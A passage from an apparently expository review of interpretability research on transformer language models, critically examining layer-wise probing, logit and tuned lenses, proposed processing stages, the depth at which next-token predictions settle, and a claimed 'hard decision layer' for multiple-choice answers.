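None of the sentences involves layer 8. The expected layers also give a misleading order, placing B before A even though the model solves A first in 60 of the 100 sentences. A few very late cases are enough to reverse the ranking.

The centre of gravity has a similar weakness. If a classifier gives half its weight to layer 2 and half to layer 22, its centre of gravity is layer 12, which it doesn't use.

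The gains are also net changes. If three words go from wrong to right at some layer and three others go from right to wrong, the gain is zero and the layer appears to do nothing. Tenney and colleagues did find revisions of this kind when they looked at single sentences.

### Single sentences that break the order

In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the word "toronto" refers to a team. Tenney and colleagues found that the entity classifiers first labelled it as a place and switched to an organisation in layers 3 to 7. The role classifiers had already labelled it as the target of the action by layer 2 or 3. In this sentence, the semantic role came before the final entity label, the reverse of the average order.

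Their other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of an organisation. The part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role classifiers began to label "China Today" as the agent in layers 6 to 9. The steps do follow the pipeline order here, but the part-of-speech and entity steps overlap, and both begin with a wrong label.

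According to the paper's abstract, BERT "can and often does" adjust the pipeline in this way, but hand-picked sentences can't show how often. A separate classifier made the prediction at each depth, so a label that changes between neighbouring layers may reflect a difference between two classifiers rather than a change in BERT. Still, the examples are a reason not to assume that BERT handles any particular sentence in the average order.

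Aoyama and Schneider (2022) give more systematic evidence that depth depends on the input. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, they looked at which words BERT predicts for a gap at each layer, which requires no trained classifier. They reproduced the main layer-wise findings of the probing studies, but also found that the layers holding syntactic and semantic information differ with a word's grammatical category. The averages therefore depend partly on the mix of words in the dataset.

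In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) dispute the averages. They re-examined the work of Tenney and colleagues and a similar 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, GridLoc, which also takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth.

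Niu and colleagues accept that BERT's structure is linguistically grounded, and dispute only that layer depth is the main explanation for it. Their objection is broader than the one about depths varying between inputs, because it covers random seeds and training rounds, which affect the probe, as well as token position, which differs between inputs. If retraining the probe is enough to change the preferred layer, aligning the inputs won't remove that variation.

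### Four stages in sixteen models

More recent accounts describe how a model arrives at its next-token prediction, instead of looking for the steps of older software. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on a million tokens of varied text. They propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
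|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join pieces of words and names into units | Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | A probe for word meaning does best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | The logit lens becomes steadily more certain from about halfway |
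| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common, and the updates grow larger |

The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the scheme a hypothesis, whereas an earlier version called it a framework.

Most of the evidence consists of averages over tokens at fixed layers. Lad and colleagues describe their results as aggregate trends and say that individual tokens may follow distinct paths, but they do not report how much tokens vary. They also say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages may occur in the same layer.

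Some of the evidence comes from the models' weights and doesn't depend on inputs. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to identify "prediction neurons", which promote particular tokens, and "suppression neurons", which demote them. In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint. They are densest at about 85% of the depth, and suppression neurons then overtake them. Because the weights are the same for every input, averaging over inputs cannot have blurred this pattern. But the weights show only where the model can promote or suppress tokens, not when it does so for a given token.

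The claim that the model is "gradually committing" to a token in the third stage is more vulnerable. It relies on a steady fall in average entropy, a measure of how widely the logit lens spreads its probability over possible tokens. Sudden drops at different layers for different inputs would produce the same curve.

Lad and colleagues infer from the second stage that semantic features exist in the middle layers before the model uses them for prediction, but to show this they would have to measure the features and the predictions on the same inputs. The word-meaning probe detects whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and the accuracies they plot range from about 52% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. If the probe were right 95% of the time once an input's meaning was readable, an accuracy of 62% would mean that the meaning was readable in only 27% of the inputs.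 The model might already make confident predictions on those inputs, and the other 73% could keep the average entropy high.

Averaging also affects how we interpret the result in the paper's title. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy. The middle layers were the least sensitive to these changes. Lad and colleagues suggest that several pathways contribute to the same output, so that predicting a token doesn't require any one of them.

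But suppose that each token in a 24-layer model depends completely on one layer, and that the tokens are spread evenly across the layers. Deleting any one layer then changes only one prediction in 24, so the model looks 96% robust on average, although no token has a backup. Counting how many of the 24 deletions change each token's prediction could distinguish this case from one in which most tokens have backups. If each token depends on its own layer, nearly every count is one. If most tokens have backups, most counts are zero, and a few fragile tokens account for nearly all the changes. Lad and colleagues already ran the full million tokens once for every layer, so the count would only require keeping the results for each token.

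Deleting the first layer, by contrast, was catastrophic in every model, which could not happen if only a small share of tokens needed that layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that it extends the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about later stages.

### Three phases in a learned lens

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) derive three phases from the tuned lens. They trained lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then analysed the correction matrix A_l that the lens had learned for each layer, rather than the lens's predictions.

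They first broke each matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the correction acts along them, and kept the top k. Then they compared the directions for neighbouring layers:

similarity of layers l and l + 1 = average of cos θ over the k principal angles θ between the two sets

Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines to sets of directions. A similarity of 1 means the lens reads from the same part of the residual stream at both layers, and 0 means the two parts are at right angles.

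Across the layers, the similarity rises, stays on a plateau and falls again. Lombardo and colleagues looked for one bend in each half of the curve and used the two bends as boundaries. The phases take up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth on average:

- In the first phase, they argue, the model writes a set of candidate tokens into the residual stream.
- In the second, it raises one candidate above the others.
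- In the third, large updates put the winner into the format that the output step requires.

To interpret the phases, they also ran the lenses on about 16 million tokens of new text and averaged the measurements over tokens. The spreads they give for phase lengths (such as ±12.4 percentage points for the second phase) appear to reflect differences between models, not between inputs.

Here the averaging starts before any measurement, because each layer has a single lens for all tokens. Suppose each token's information switches abruptly from one direction to a perpendicular one, and 10% of the tokens switch at each of ten successive layers. Suppose also that the lens reads along a weighted blend of the two directions, like a difference-of-averages probe. (A tuned lens is more complicated, so this is only an illustration.) The similarity between neighbouring layers then never drops below 0.98,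 whereas it would drop to 0 if all the tokens switched at the same layer. The long plateau is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in every token, provided they are scattered across layers.

A fall in similarity is harder to explain by scatter, so the third phase could reflect changes that many tokens undergo at nearly the same depth. A simpler possibility is that the fall comes from noise. Near the output, the logit lens works almost as well as the trained one, so the trained lens's correction is small. The similarity ignores the size of the correction, and the leading directions of a very small matrix may be mostly noise.

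The average hit rates are ambiguous in the same way. At the first layer, the lens's top token already matches the model's final one at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, depending on the model, and this share reaches about 56% in the second phase. With the logit lens, the share in that phase is only 3–10%. This casts further doubt on the second of the four stages, because its uncertain predictions came from a logit lens. But early hits may come partly from the lens itself, which can learn that "of" often follows "because" even if the layers contribute nothing.

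Lombardo and colleagues also divide how often the final token is in the lens's top five by how often it ranks first. This ratio is about 2 at the first layer and falls to between 1.2 and 1.5 in the last phase, which they interpret as one leading candidate becoming favored over the others. But the ratio can also fall when the final token was not a leading candidate. Suppose it ranks first at 30% of positions and is in the top five at 60%. If it then jumps from well outside the top five to first at another 25% of positions, the figures become 55% and 85%, and the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.5. Distinguishing the two cases requires the ranks of individual tokens.

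### The argument from repetition

Both groups argue that patterns found in so many models must reflect real organisation. Lad and colleagues note that their stages appear in models of different architectures and sizes. Lombardo and colleagues find the same geometry in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, although the feed-forward parts of the layers do most of the early processing in Qwen2.5 and share it more evenly with attention in OLMo2. The boundaries also stay in much the same place when k changes. Lombardo and colleagues add that a mathematical analysis by Bruno and colleagues found three phases in an idealised transformer, though the last phase in that analysis was slow rather than abrupt as in their own results.

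Earlier work on BERT supports a weaker version of this argument. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order of tasks in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, although no single layer contained all the important information. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues found in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with a different training objective, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. The order of the tasks may therefore be more consistent across models than their positions are.

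Finding similar curves in different models makes it unlikely that the curves come from noise or from the quirks of one training run. It is much weaker evidence about single inputs, because if every model is tested on a similar mixture of easy and hard tokens, the averaged curves will resemble each other whether or not the tokens change at the same depth.

The recent accounts also differ from each other. Lad and colleagues place a major change near the midpoint, where models begin to turn features into predictions, but in Lombardo and colleagues' geometric analysis the midpoint falls inside the plateau. Lad and colleagues describe their stages as fractions of the depth, whereas Lombardo and colleagues find that the first and last phases take up a nearly fixed number of layers. In Qwen2.5, each extra layer lengthens the middle phase by about 0.89 layers. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that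 deeper models use their extra layers mainly to choose between candidates, but the plateau would also lengthen if transition depths varied more from input to input in deeper models.

Changing the text can test whether a stage is tied to particular layers or depends on the input. The boundaries between stages should stay in place if layers have fixed roles, but should shift to earlier layers on easier text if each token moves through the stages at its own pace. Lombardo and colleagues could make this comparison because their evaluation text comes from six sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, but they pooled the sources to reduce bias towards any one of them.

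## The layer at which next-token predictions settle

Researchers who describe stages average over tokens and then look for boundaries. They can instead record a depth for each token, such as the first-hit layer or the lock-in layer, and then compare tokens. Researchers don't always distinguish these two layers.

### Two depths for each prediction

The first-hit layer is the first layer at which the readout gives the target answer, and the lock-in layer is the first from which the readout's answer no longer changes. For example, if a six-layer model is given "The capital of France is" and the top tokens at layers 1 to 6 are "the", "Paris", "a", "Paris", "Paris" and "Paris", the first-hit layer is 2 and the lock-in layer is 4. If the top token at layer 6 were "a" instead, the first-hit layer for "Paris" would still be 2, but the lock-in layer would be 6 and the final answer would be wrong.

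The first hit also depends on the choice of target. If the target is the model's own final prediction, every input has a first hit, and it never comes after the lock-in. If the target is the word that actually follows in the text, many inputs never have one.

The lock-in layer is the older idea, which Baldock and colleagues introduced for image classifiers as "prediction depth" in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021). After each layer, they classified an image using the training images with the most similar activations. An image's prediction depth is the layer from which this classification always agrees with the network's final one, or zero if they agree from the start. They used it to measure difficulty, on the view that a network effectively classifies easy images within a few layers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still uses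 it that way. For language models, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues made similar measurements possible at early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

Readout errors widen the gap between the first-hit layer and the lock-in layer. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the answer to every input becomes readable in a single step at layer 18. At each earlier layer, the readout has a 5% chance of hitting the answer by luck, and at each layer from 18 to 31 it has a 5% chance of missing it. The readout at layer 32 is the model's actual output, so it has no errors. If the errors are independent, 58% of inputs have a first hit before layer 18, and 51% lock in after layer 18. The average first-hit layer is about 12 and the average lock-in layer is about 22. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to occur together, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but a single error can still make the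 first hit earlier or the lock-in later.

### Right answers that GPT-2 loses

*Darkness Visible* contains a table that allows the comparison on real text. It covers GPT-2 Small, whose twelve layers carry the numbers 0 to 11, and 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The target is the token that actually comes next. One column has the heading "First lock-in", but the caption defines it as the percentage of tokens that first reach top-1 accuracy at that layer, so it counts first hits. Adding up that column gives the last column here:

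| After layer | Logit-lens accuracy | Tuned-lens accuracy | First hits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 46.9% |

A token that has locked in on the right answer by some layer is right at that layer, and a token that is right there has had its first hit by then. The accuracy curve must therefore run between two others:

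share locked in on the right answer ≤ accuracy ≤ share with a first hit

In GPT-2 the three don't coincide, as they would if every token switched from wrong to right once and for good. By layer 5, 19.0% of tokens have had a first hit but only 16.2% are right, and the gap grows to 4.6 points at layer 8 and 7.9 points at layer 11. The tokens in the gap had the right answer in first place at an earlier layer and then lost it. At the last layer there are about 16,000 of them, one in six of all the tokens that were ever right. The number of tokens that lose the right answer at some layer is at least this high, because the final gap excludes those that recover it by the last layer.

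The averaged curve is therefore not a pure record of single steps. From one layer to the next,

change in accuracy = first hits + recoveries − losses

At layer 11, for example, 3.0% of tokens have their first hit, but accuracy rises by only 1.7 points. The changes in accuracy from layer to layer form a histogram of transition depths only if recoveries and losses are negligible or cancel out.

The table only sets bounds on when predictions lock in. At most 29.7% of tokens can have locked in on the right answer by layer 8, because only 29.7% are right at that layer. Since 39.0% are right at the end, at least 9.3% of tokens must lock in at layers 9 to 11, the last quarter of the network. These make up nearly a quarter of the tokens GPT-2 gets right.

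Some of the losses may come from small differences between the tuned lenses of neighbouring layers rather than from GPT-2. *Darkness Visible* also counts gains and losses within layer 11, across the feed-forward part that follows attention. Among 77,950 tokens where seven neurons associated with predictable text were all active, the correct answer became the top prediction in 7,674 cases and lost that position in 3,530. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, but the top prediction switched between right and wrong for 14.4% of these tokens.

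The paper describes layers 7 to 9 as a "decision" phase because accuracy rises fastest there. These layers account for 38% of all first hits, so most tokens that are ever predicted correctly are first predicted correctly at other layers. A fifth of first hits come before layer 1. Three examples in the paper also fall outside the decision phase: "Lincoln" after "Abraham" settles at layer 0, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reaches first place only at layer 11.

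### Which tokens settle late

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured how the depth at which predictions settle varies with the kind of word. They gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, 100,000 for each part of speech, and used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this is on average around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

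A difference this large affects any averaged curve. If half the words settle at layer 5 and half at layer 20, the transition depths have an SD of 7.5 layers, even with no variation within either group. That is almost twice the scatter in the earlier 32-layer example.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the lock-in layer, where the final prediction takes first place and keeps it through the last layer. They found the same pattern, so the early arrival of function words is not just due to chance first hits that later disappear. Their "early exit" test, which checks how often the top token at an intermediate layer matches the final prediction, gives the same result, but it uses the same tuned lens and so is not independent support.

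The position of a token within an answer has a similar effect. For "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model produces "New York City" one token at a time. Among three-token answers that Pythia-6.9B gets right, the first token appears at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Single-token answers appear at around layer 15.

These averages come from partly different questions, since the data include 409 prompts for the first token of a three-token answer but 846 for the second and 924 for the third. Some of the difference between positions could therefore reflect the questions. The contrast between short and long answers also did not hold when the models recalled a wrong fact: answers of several tokens took no more layers than single-token ones, though in two-token answers the second token still settled at an earlier layer than the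 first.

Word type and position change what the model has to work out, so a prediction that settles at a later layer might only reflect a harder problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were. The models read a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C, and had to predict D. The tokens were drawn from four bands by frequency in the training data. All but the smallest of the five Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band.

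Rare tokens nevertheless converged on the final prediction later in all five models. The gap between the rarest and most common bands was largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 28% of the model's depth, or about 6.6 of its 24 layers. Makou and colleagues then repeated the measurement with tuned lenses, in case the logit lens was worse at decoding rare tokens. The gap shrank to about 5 layers in Pythia-1.4B and was between 0.73 and 1.25 times as large as before in the other models. They trained these lenses on random sequences rather than the copying task, so the calibration may be imperfect, but the mismatch would have to be severe to explain a delay that remains in every model.

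The same experiments suggest that rare and common tokens go through the same computation at different speeds. Makou and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and replaced the vector at the last position of one run with the vector from the other. The output followed the donor prompt in at least 94% of cases in every model but the smallest, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. However, they report this for the layer where swapping worked best, which in three models is the last layer, where the swapped vector almost completely determines the output. The results for Pythia-1B (layer 13 of 16) and Pythia-1.4B (layer 21 of 24) are more informative, and there too the success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by less than half a percentage point.

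Corrections for latency jitter assume a similar situation, in which each trial contains the same response at a different delay. It is unclear why rare tokens take longer. Makou and colleagues ruled out the length of the tokens' embedding vectors as the cause and found only slightly larger contributions from late feed-forward layers.

In *LayerLens*, a master's project, Rathi (2026) found a similar order in the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, where conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at 27.9. The layer numbers themselves mean little because Rathi used the logit lens, required a token's rank to stay exactly the same for five layers, and assigned the last layer to tokens that never met this condition.

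### When the lens supplies the answer

The logit lens can make an answer seem to appear late and suddenly when a later layer merely rewrites it in the output format. In GPT-2, the logit-lens curve reaches half its final height about 1.3 layers after the tuned-lens curve does. Both lenses read the same activations, so this difference comes entirely from the readout. The results differ even more in the first layers of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, where most of the logit lens's top-ranked tokens are rare. In the first layers of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens are among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions.

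Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them. But a tuned lens would give the same result if it could extract almost no information from the early vectors. The lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, and without other information it matches them best by assigning every token its average probability, which puts the most common token first. The constant vector that the lens adds can encode these averages without any information from the early vectors.

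They first tested for such a bias by comparing the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average at the final layer. The two matched, but training should produce that match even in a lens that learns only averages, so it doesn't rule out a bias. They then retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. Its weight in training is therefore unlikely to explain why it ranks so high. The result doesn't show whether the model has made a guess or merely hasn't yet supplied anything to contradict one.

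The distinction between first hit and lock-in affects the depth measured for common words. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the top token is a very common one for 75% of inputs, and about four-fifths of these tokens differ from the final prediction. The remaining fifth, about 15% of all inputs, already match it. Since 33% of final predictions are very common tokens, nearly half of those already rank first at layer 1. If "the" is the lens's default and the model ends up predicting "the", the first hit comes immediately. The lock-in may come just as early, so switching measures doesn't remove the problem.

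GPT-2's first 3.5% of hits look much like this. They occur before any layer has run, and "the" makes up 4–5% of Wikipedia text by Gupta and colleagues' count, so a lens that always gave "the" would have done at least as well. A researcher could control for this by comparing each input's early top token with the final prediction for a different, randomly chosen input. Any remaining agreement is due to defaults, and the researcher could subtract it before interpreting early first hits.

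Swapping vectors between runs requires no lens. When Makou and colleagues swapped the vector at the last position at layers 0 to 2, the output never followed the donor prompt. At the best layer, it did so in 92–98% of cases in all but the smallest model. Somewhere between these layers, the vector begins to carry the information the model needs for the answer, in whatever format. This is a different event from the answer becoming readable. A swap can fail even when the answer is already present, because later layers still read the rest of the prompt and can overwrite the answer. A swap can also succeed before any lens shows the answer, if the vector contains only the information from which later layers compute it.

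### The case for gradual refinement

Perhaps nothing abrupt happens in most inputs. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, and deleting a middle layer usually leaves the prediction intact, so many layers may each improve the prediction a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a hypothetical example of a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B. The token C enters the top 20 at layer 6, and later layers amplify it until it ranks first at the end. There is also some evidence from real tokens. Of the 36,323 tokens that Rathi classified, 6,308 rose steadily and entered the top 100 before the middle of the network. About two-thirds followed a flat or erratic course instead, so steady improvement describes only some tokens, at least as measured with the logit lens.

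According to Gupta and colleagues, Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's top token often locks in before the last layer, while later layers keep adjusting its margin over its competitors. The layer at which the token locks in doesn't reflect those later changes. Rank and probability can even move in opposite directions. Across GPT-2's last feed-forward part, the right answer ranked first more often (accuracy rose by 5.3 points over 77,950 tokens), but its average probability fell by 2 points.

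A first-hit layer cannot refute the gradual view, because a slowly growing lead over the nearest rival still passes zero at a single layer. Suppose that every token's lead, measured in logits, grows by the same small amount at each layer:

lead after layer l = starting lead + 0.5 · l

If the starting leads have a mean of −9 and an SD of 2, the first hits have a mean of layer 18 and an SD of 4 layers. The example of perfect steps at scattered depths has the same distribution. But here, with a single rival, a token's probability takes almost nine layers to climb from 10% to 90%.

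The same model accounts for the differences between kinds of token. At half a logit per layer, a determiner that takes first place at layer 5 starts 2.5 logits behind, and a noun that takes first place at layer 20 starts 10 behind. The difference of 7.5 logits corresponds to odds about 1,800 times lower, and a word that occurs once in 40,000 tokens is rarer than "the" by roughly that factor. Differences in frequency could therefore produce the gap between nouns and determiners even if the layers process both in the same way. Rare tokens in the copying task would also start further behind, and "York" would start well ahead after "New". The rate of half a logit per layer is assumed for the example, but the argument holds for any steady rate of about that size.

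Answers that GPT-2 reaches and then loses are also consistent with this view. A common word can start as the top token and then fall behind another token whose score has been growing slowly across layers. The top token changes suddenly, at a layer that has no special role, even though the common word's lead shrinks gradually.

Using several rank thresholds gives a better test than using one. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the final prediction crosses each threshold, and plotted the average layer for each. If every token jumped from below all the thresholds to first place in a single layer, the averages would be the same, even if different tokens jumped at very different layers. If tokens climb slowly, they enter the top 100 well before they reach first place, so the averages differ. The difference between two averages equals the average difference within single tokens,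 so variation between inputs can't create it.

An average climb of six layers could mean that every token takes six layers, or that half take twelve and the other half jump at once. Tokens that enter the top 100 early by chance would also lengthen the average climb, and this is likely for common words because a tuned lens favors them by default. The distribution of climb lengths for individual tokens, excluding common words, would show which of these is happening.

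## Multiple-choice answers that appear at one shared layer

Predictions in ordinary text settle at widely different depths, so an averaged layer curve describes few of them well. An averaged curve can describe answers to multiple-choice questions much better. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that a model's choice of letter appears abruptly, at the same layer for most questions.

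They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level problems). Every question had four options, and the prompt ended with an opening bracket, so that the next token should be a letter. From the logit-lens ranking of the four letters at each layer, they noted the rank of the letter the model eventually chose. The "hard decision layer" is the one where the average of this rank improves most. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

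| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy one layer earlier | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy | Average rank of eventual choice at that layer (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 (0.10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 (0.81) |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 (0.66) |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 (1.01) |

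The caption of the paper's main table is ambiguous about whether the first two accuracies come from neighbouring layers or are averages over many layers. Two other tables repeat the QASC figures and label them as the accuracies at the hard decision layer and the layer just before it. The ranks also fit this reading. With 100 questions, an average rank of 1.01 and an SD of 0.10 mean that Qwen's eventual choice ranked first at layer 25 on 99 questions and second on one. Accuracy at that layer can therefore differ from final accuracy by at most one question, which matches the reported accuracies.

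### How much scatter a sharp average allows

At least 61 of the 100 questions went from wrong to right at layer 25 in Qwen, since the gain in accuracy is net of any questions that went from right to wrong. This jump accounts for nearly all of the rise from guessing, at 25%, to the model's final accuracy of 86%. In the earlier 32-layer example, where transition depths had an SD of 4, the steepest layer contributed only about 10% of the rise.

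As with Kimi-Audio's jump, the rise is so sharp that the depths can't vary much and the change on each question can't be very slow. Even if 99 questions settled at layer 25 and the last one at layer 36, the SD of the depths would be only 1.1 layers. This assumes that no question settled earlier. Accuracy at layer 24 is close to chance, which suggests that few did, but given the sampling error on 100 questions, up to about one in six could have.

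In Llama, accuracy rises by 39 points at layer 18 and by another 17 points afterwards. The average rank and its SD imply that the eventual choice ranked first on 62 to 68 questions at layer 18, so about a third of the questions settled later. Suppose the rest all settled at layer 18. The SD of the settling layer would be about half a layer if the late third settled at layer 19, but 4.2 layers if it was spread evenly over layers 19 to 32, slightly more than in the example that produced a smooth ramp. A large jump in the average guarantees that many inputs settle at one layer, but the others can settle at almost any layer.

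The late third matters for Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's suggestion to save computation by deleting the layers after the hard decision layer. In Llama, this would remove almost 44% of the network. Qwen would lose at most three points of accuracy on any dataset, but Llama would lose 14 to 17 points on every dataset except SuperGPQA.

### What follows from the definition alone

Every model has a hard decision layer by definition, because every curve is steepest somewhere. Grouping the letters by the model's final choice also guarantees that the chosen letter ranks first at the last layer for every input. If a model ordered the four letters at random at each layer, the letter it finally chose would have an average rank of about 2.5 with an SD of 1.12 at every earlier layer, then a rank of exactly 1 with an SD of zero at the last. Under this definition, the model would make a very hard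 decision at its last layer.

The fall in Qwen's SD, from 1.07 at layer 24 to 0.10 at layer 25, is not separate evidence either. Ranks can't go below 1, so an average close to 1 always comes with a small SD.

These objections do not undermine the jump in accuracy, because accuracy depends on the correct answer and its definition does not force it to rise. They also do not undermine the timing of Qwen's agreement with its final choice, which comes 11 layers before the end. Qwen's choice is just as firm on questions it gets wrong. On SuperGPQA, its final accuracy is only 41%, but its final choice already has an average rank of 1.05 at layer 25.

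The claim that models guess until the hard decision layer holds less well for Mistral. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral is right on 45% of questions one layer before the hard decision layer. This is well above chance, so the answers to a fair number of questions had probably settled by then.

The paper also claims that the layer is the same for every dataset, but its results for two of the models contradict this. On SuperGPQA, Granite's steepest layer moves from 32 to 33 and Llama's from 18 to 23. Llama's accuracy on this dataset rises from 29% to 41% at layer 23 and ends at 32%, not far above chance. The answer Llama eventually chooses rises by only about half a rank at that layer, compared with 0.93 on QASC. When a curve has no dominant step, noise in a sample of 100 questions can determine which layer is steepest.

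### New labels, more options and fine-tuning

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal repeated the QASC test on Qwen and Llama with different labels for the options. The steepest layer did not move, but the size of the jump changed:

| Labels | Qwen at layers 24, 25 and 36 | Llama at layers 17, 18 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 31%, 70%, 72% | 28%, 59%, 74% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 31%, 73%, 75% | 43%, 68%, 71% |
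| i, ii, iii, iv | 27%, 57%, 77% | 42%, 56%, 73% |

With roman numerals as labels, Qwen gains 20 points of accuracy instead of two after layer 25. The questions are the same and its final accuracy is slightly higher, so the labels must be delaying the answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suspect that roman numerals are less common in the multiple-choice questions in training data. The averaged accuracies can't show whether the answers to all questions now change more slowly or the answers to some questions change later.

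Changing the number of options made less difference. With three, four or five options, the steepest rise stayed at layer 25 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama, and Qwen always came within two points of its final accuracy by layer 25.

Fine-tuning both models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, left Qwen's layer at 25 on every dataset. Llama's stayed at 18 on three datasets but moved from 23 to 18 on SuperGPQA. This is another exception to the claim that the layer never moves, although it brings SuperGPQA into line with the other datasets. Fine-tuning did not make more of Llama's answers appear at layer 18, however. On CommonsenseQA, 26 points of accuracy came after that layer, compared with 17 before fine-tuning.

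Light fine-tuning leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place, so it can't establish the paper's conclusion that the hard decision layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture and not a product of training. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord et al., 2024) tracked Olmo 7B's accuracy during training on a simple task in which the prompt states an object's colour and the model must give the letter of the matching option. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The architecture didn't change, so training must have created the mechanism that picks the letter.

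### Why every question may have to wait for the same layer

Neurons remain available throughout a trial, so a process in the brain can start whenever its input is ready. A transformer runs each layer once, in a fixed order, at every token position. *No Free Swap* (2026) points out that these layers share a design but have different learned weights, so a computation can happen only at a layer whose weights implement it. If layer 25 is the only one that can turn a chosen option into its letter, that step happens at layer 25 for every question, however early the choice is ready.

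Experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues on the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct come close to showing such a bottleneck. They ran the model on two versions of a question, with the correct option under a different letter in each, and swapped the vectors at the last position between the runs, one layer at a time. In the colour task, the swap had no effect on the predicted letter before layer 24, but from layer 24 onwards the output followed the run that supplied the vector.

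Layer 24 was also the main layer for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects. Within layer 24, a single attention head (one of 32 parallel units that move information between positions) was responsible. The key layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets and letters within a model, as expected from the fixed-weights argument. The results are averages over questions, but an average would not change this sharply if the key layer varied much between questions.

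Because the weights are fixed, a model can also compute an intermediate result too late to use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Lennon usually became readable in the early layers and Ono in later ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes fails because the layers after the first step no longer contain the fact needed for the second.

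To test this, they took the vector from a later layer, fed it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. On questions where the model knew both facts but had failed to combine them, this produced the right answer in 32–66% of cases, depending on the model and the token position. A case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so some successes may be luck.

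### When several layers can do the same work

Answers stop appearing at one shared layer across inputs if the model can perform the same step at more than one layer. Models still work when some middle layers are deleted, which suggests that this may be possible, and *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that these layers also appear to share one format for their vectors. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice improved accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro. Skipping layers after layer 25 made little difference, as expected if the letter is settled by then, though the hard decision layer of 25 comes from the smaller Qwen3-4B.

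Two layers can produce similar vectors without performing the same computation, so *No Free Swap* tests whether layers are interchangeable by swapping them and measuring how much the model's output changes.

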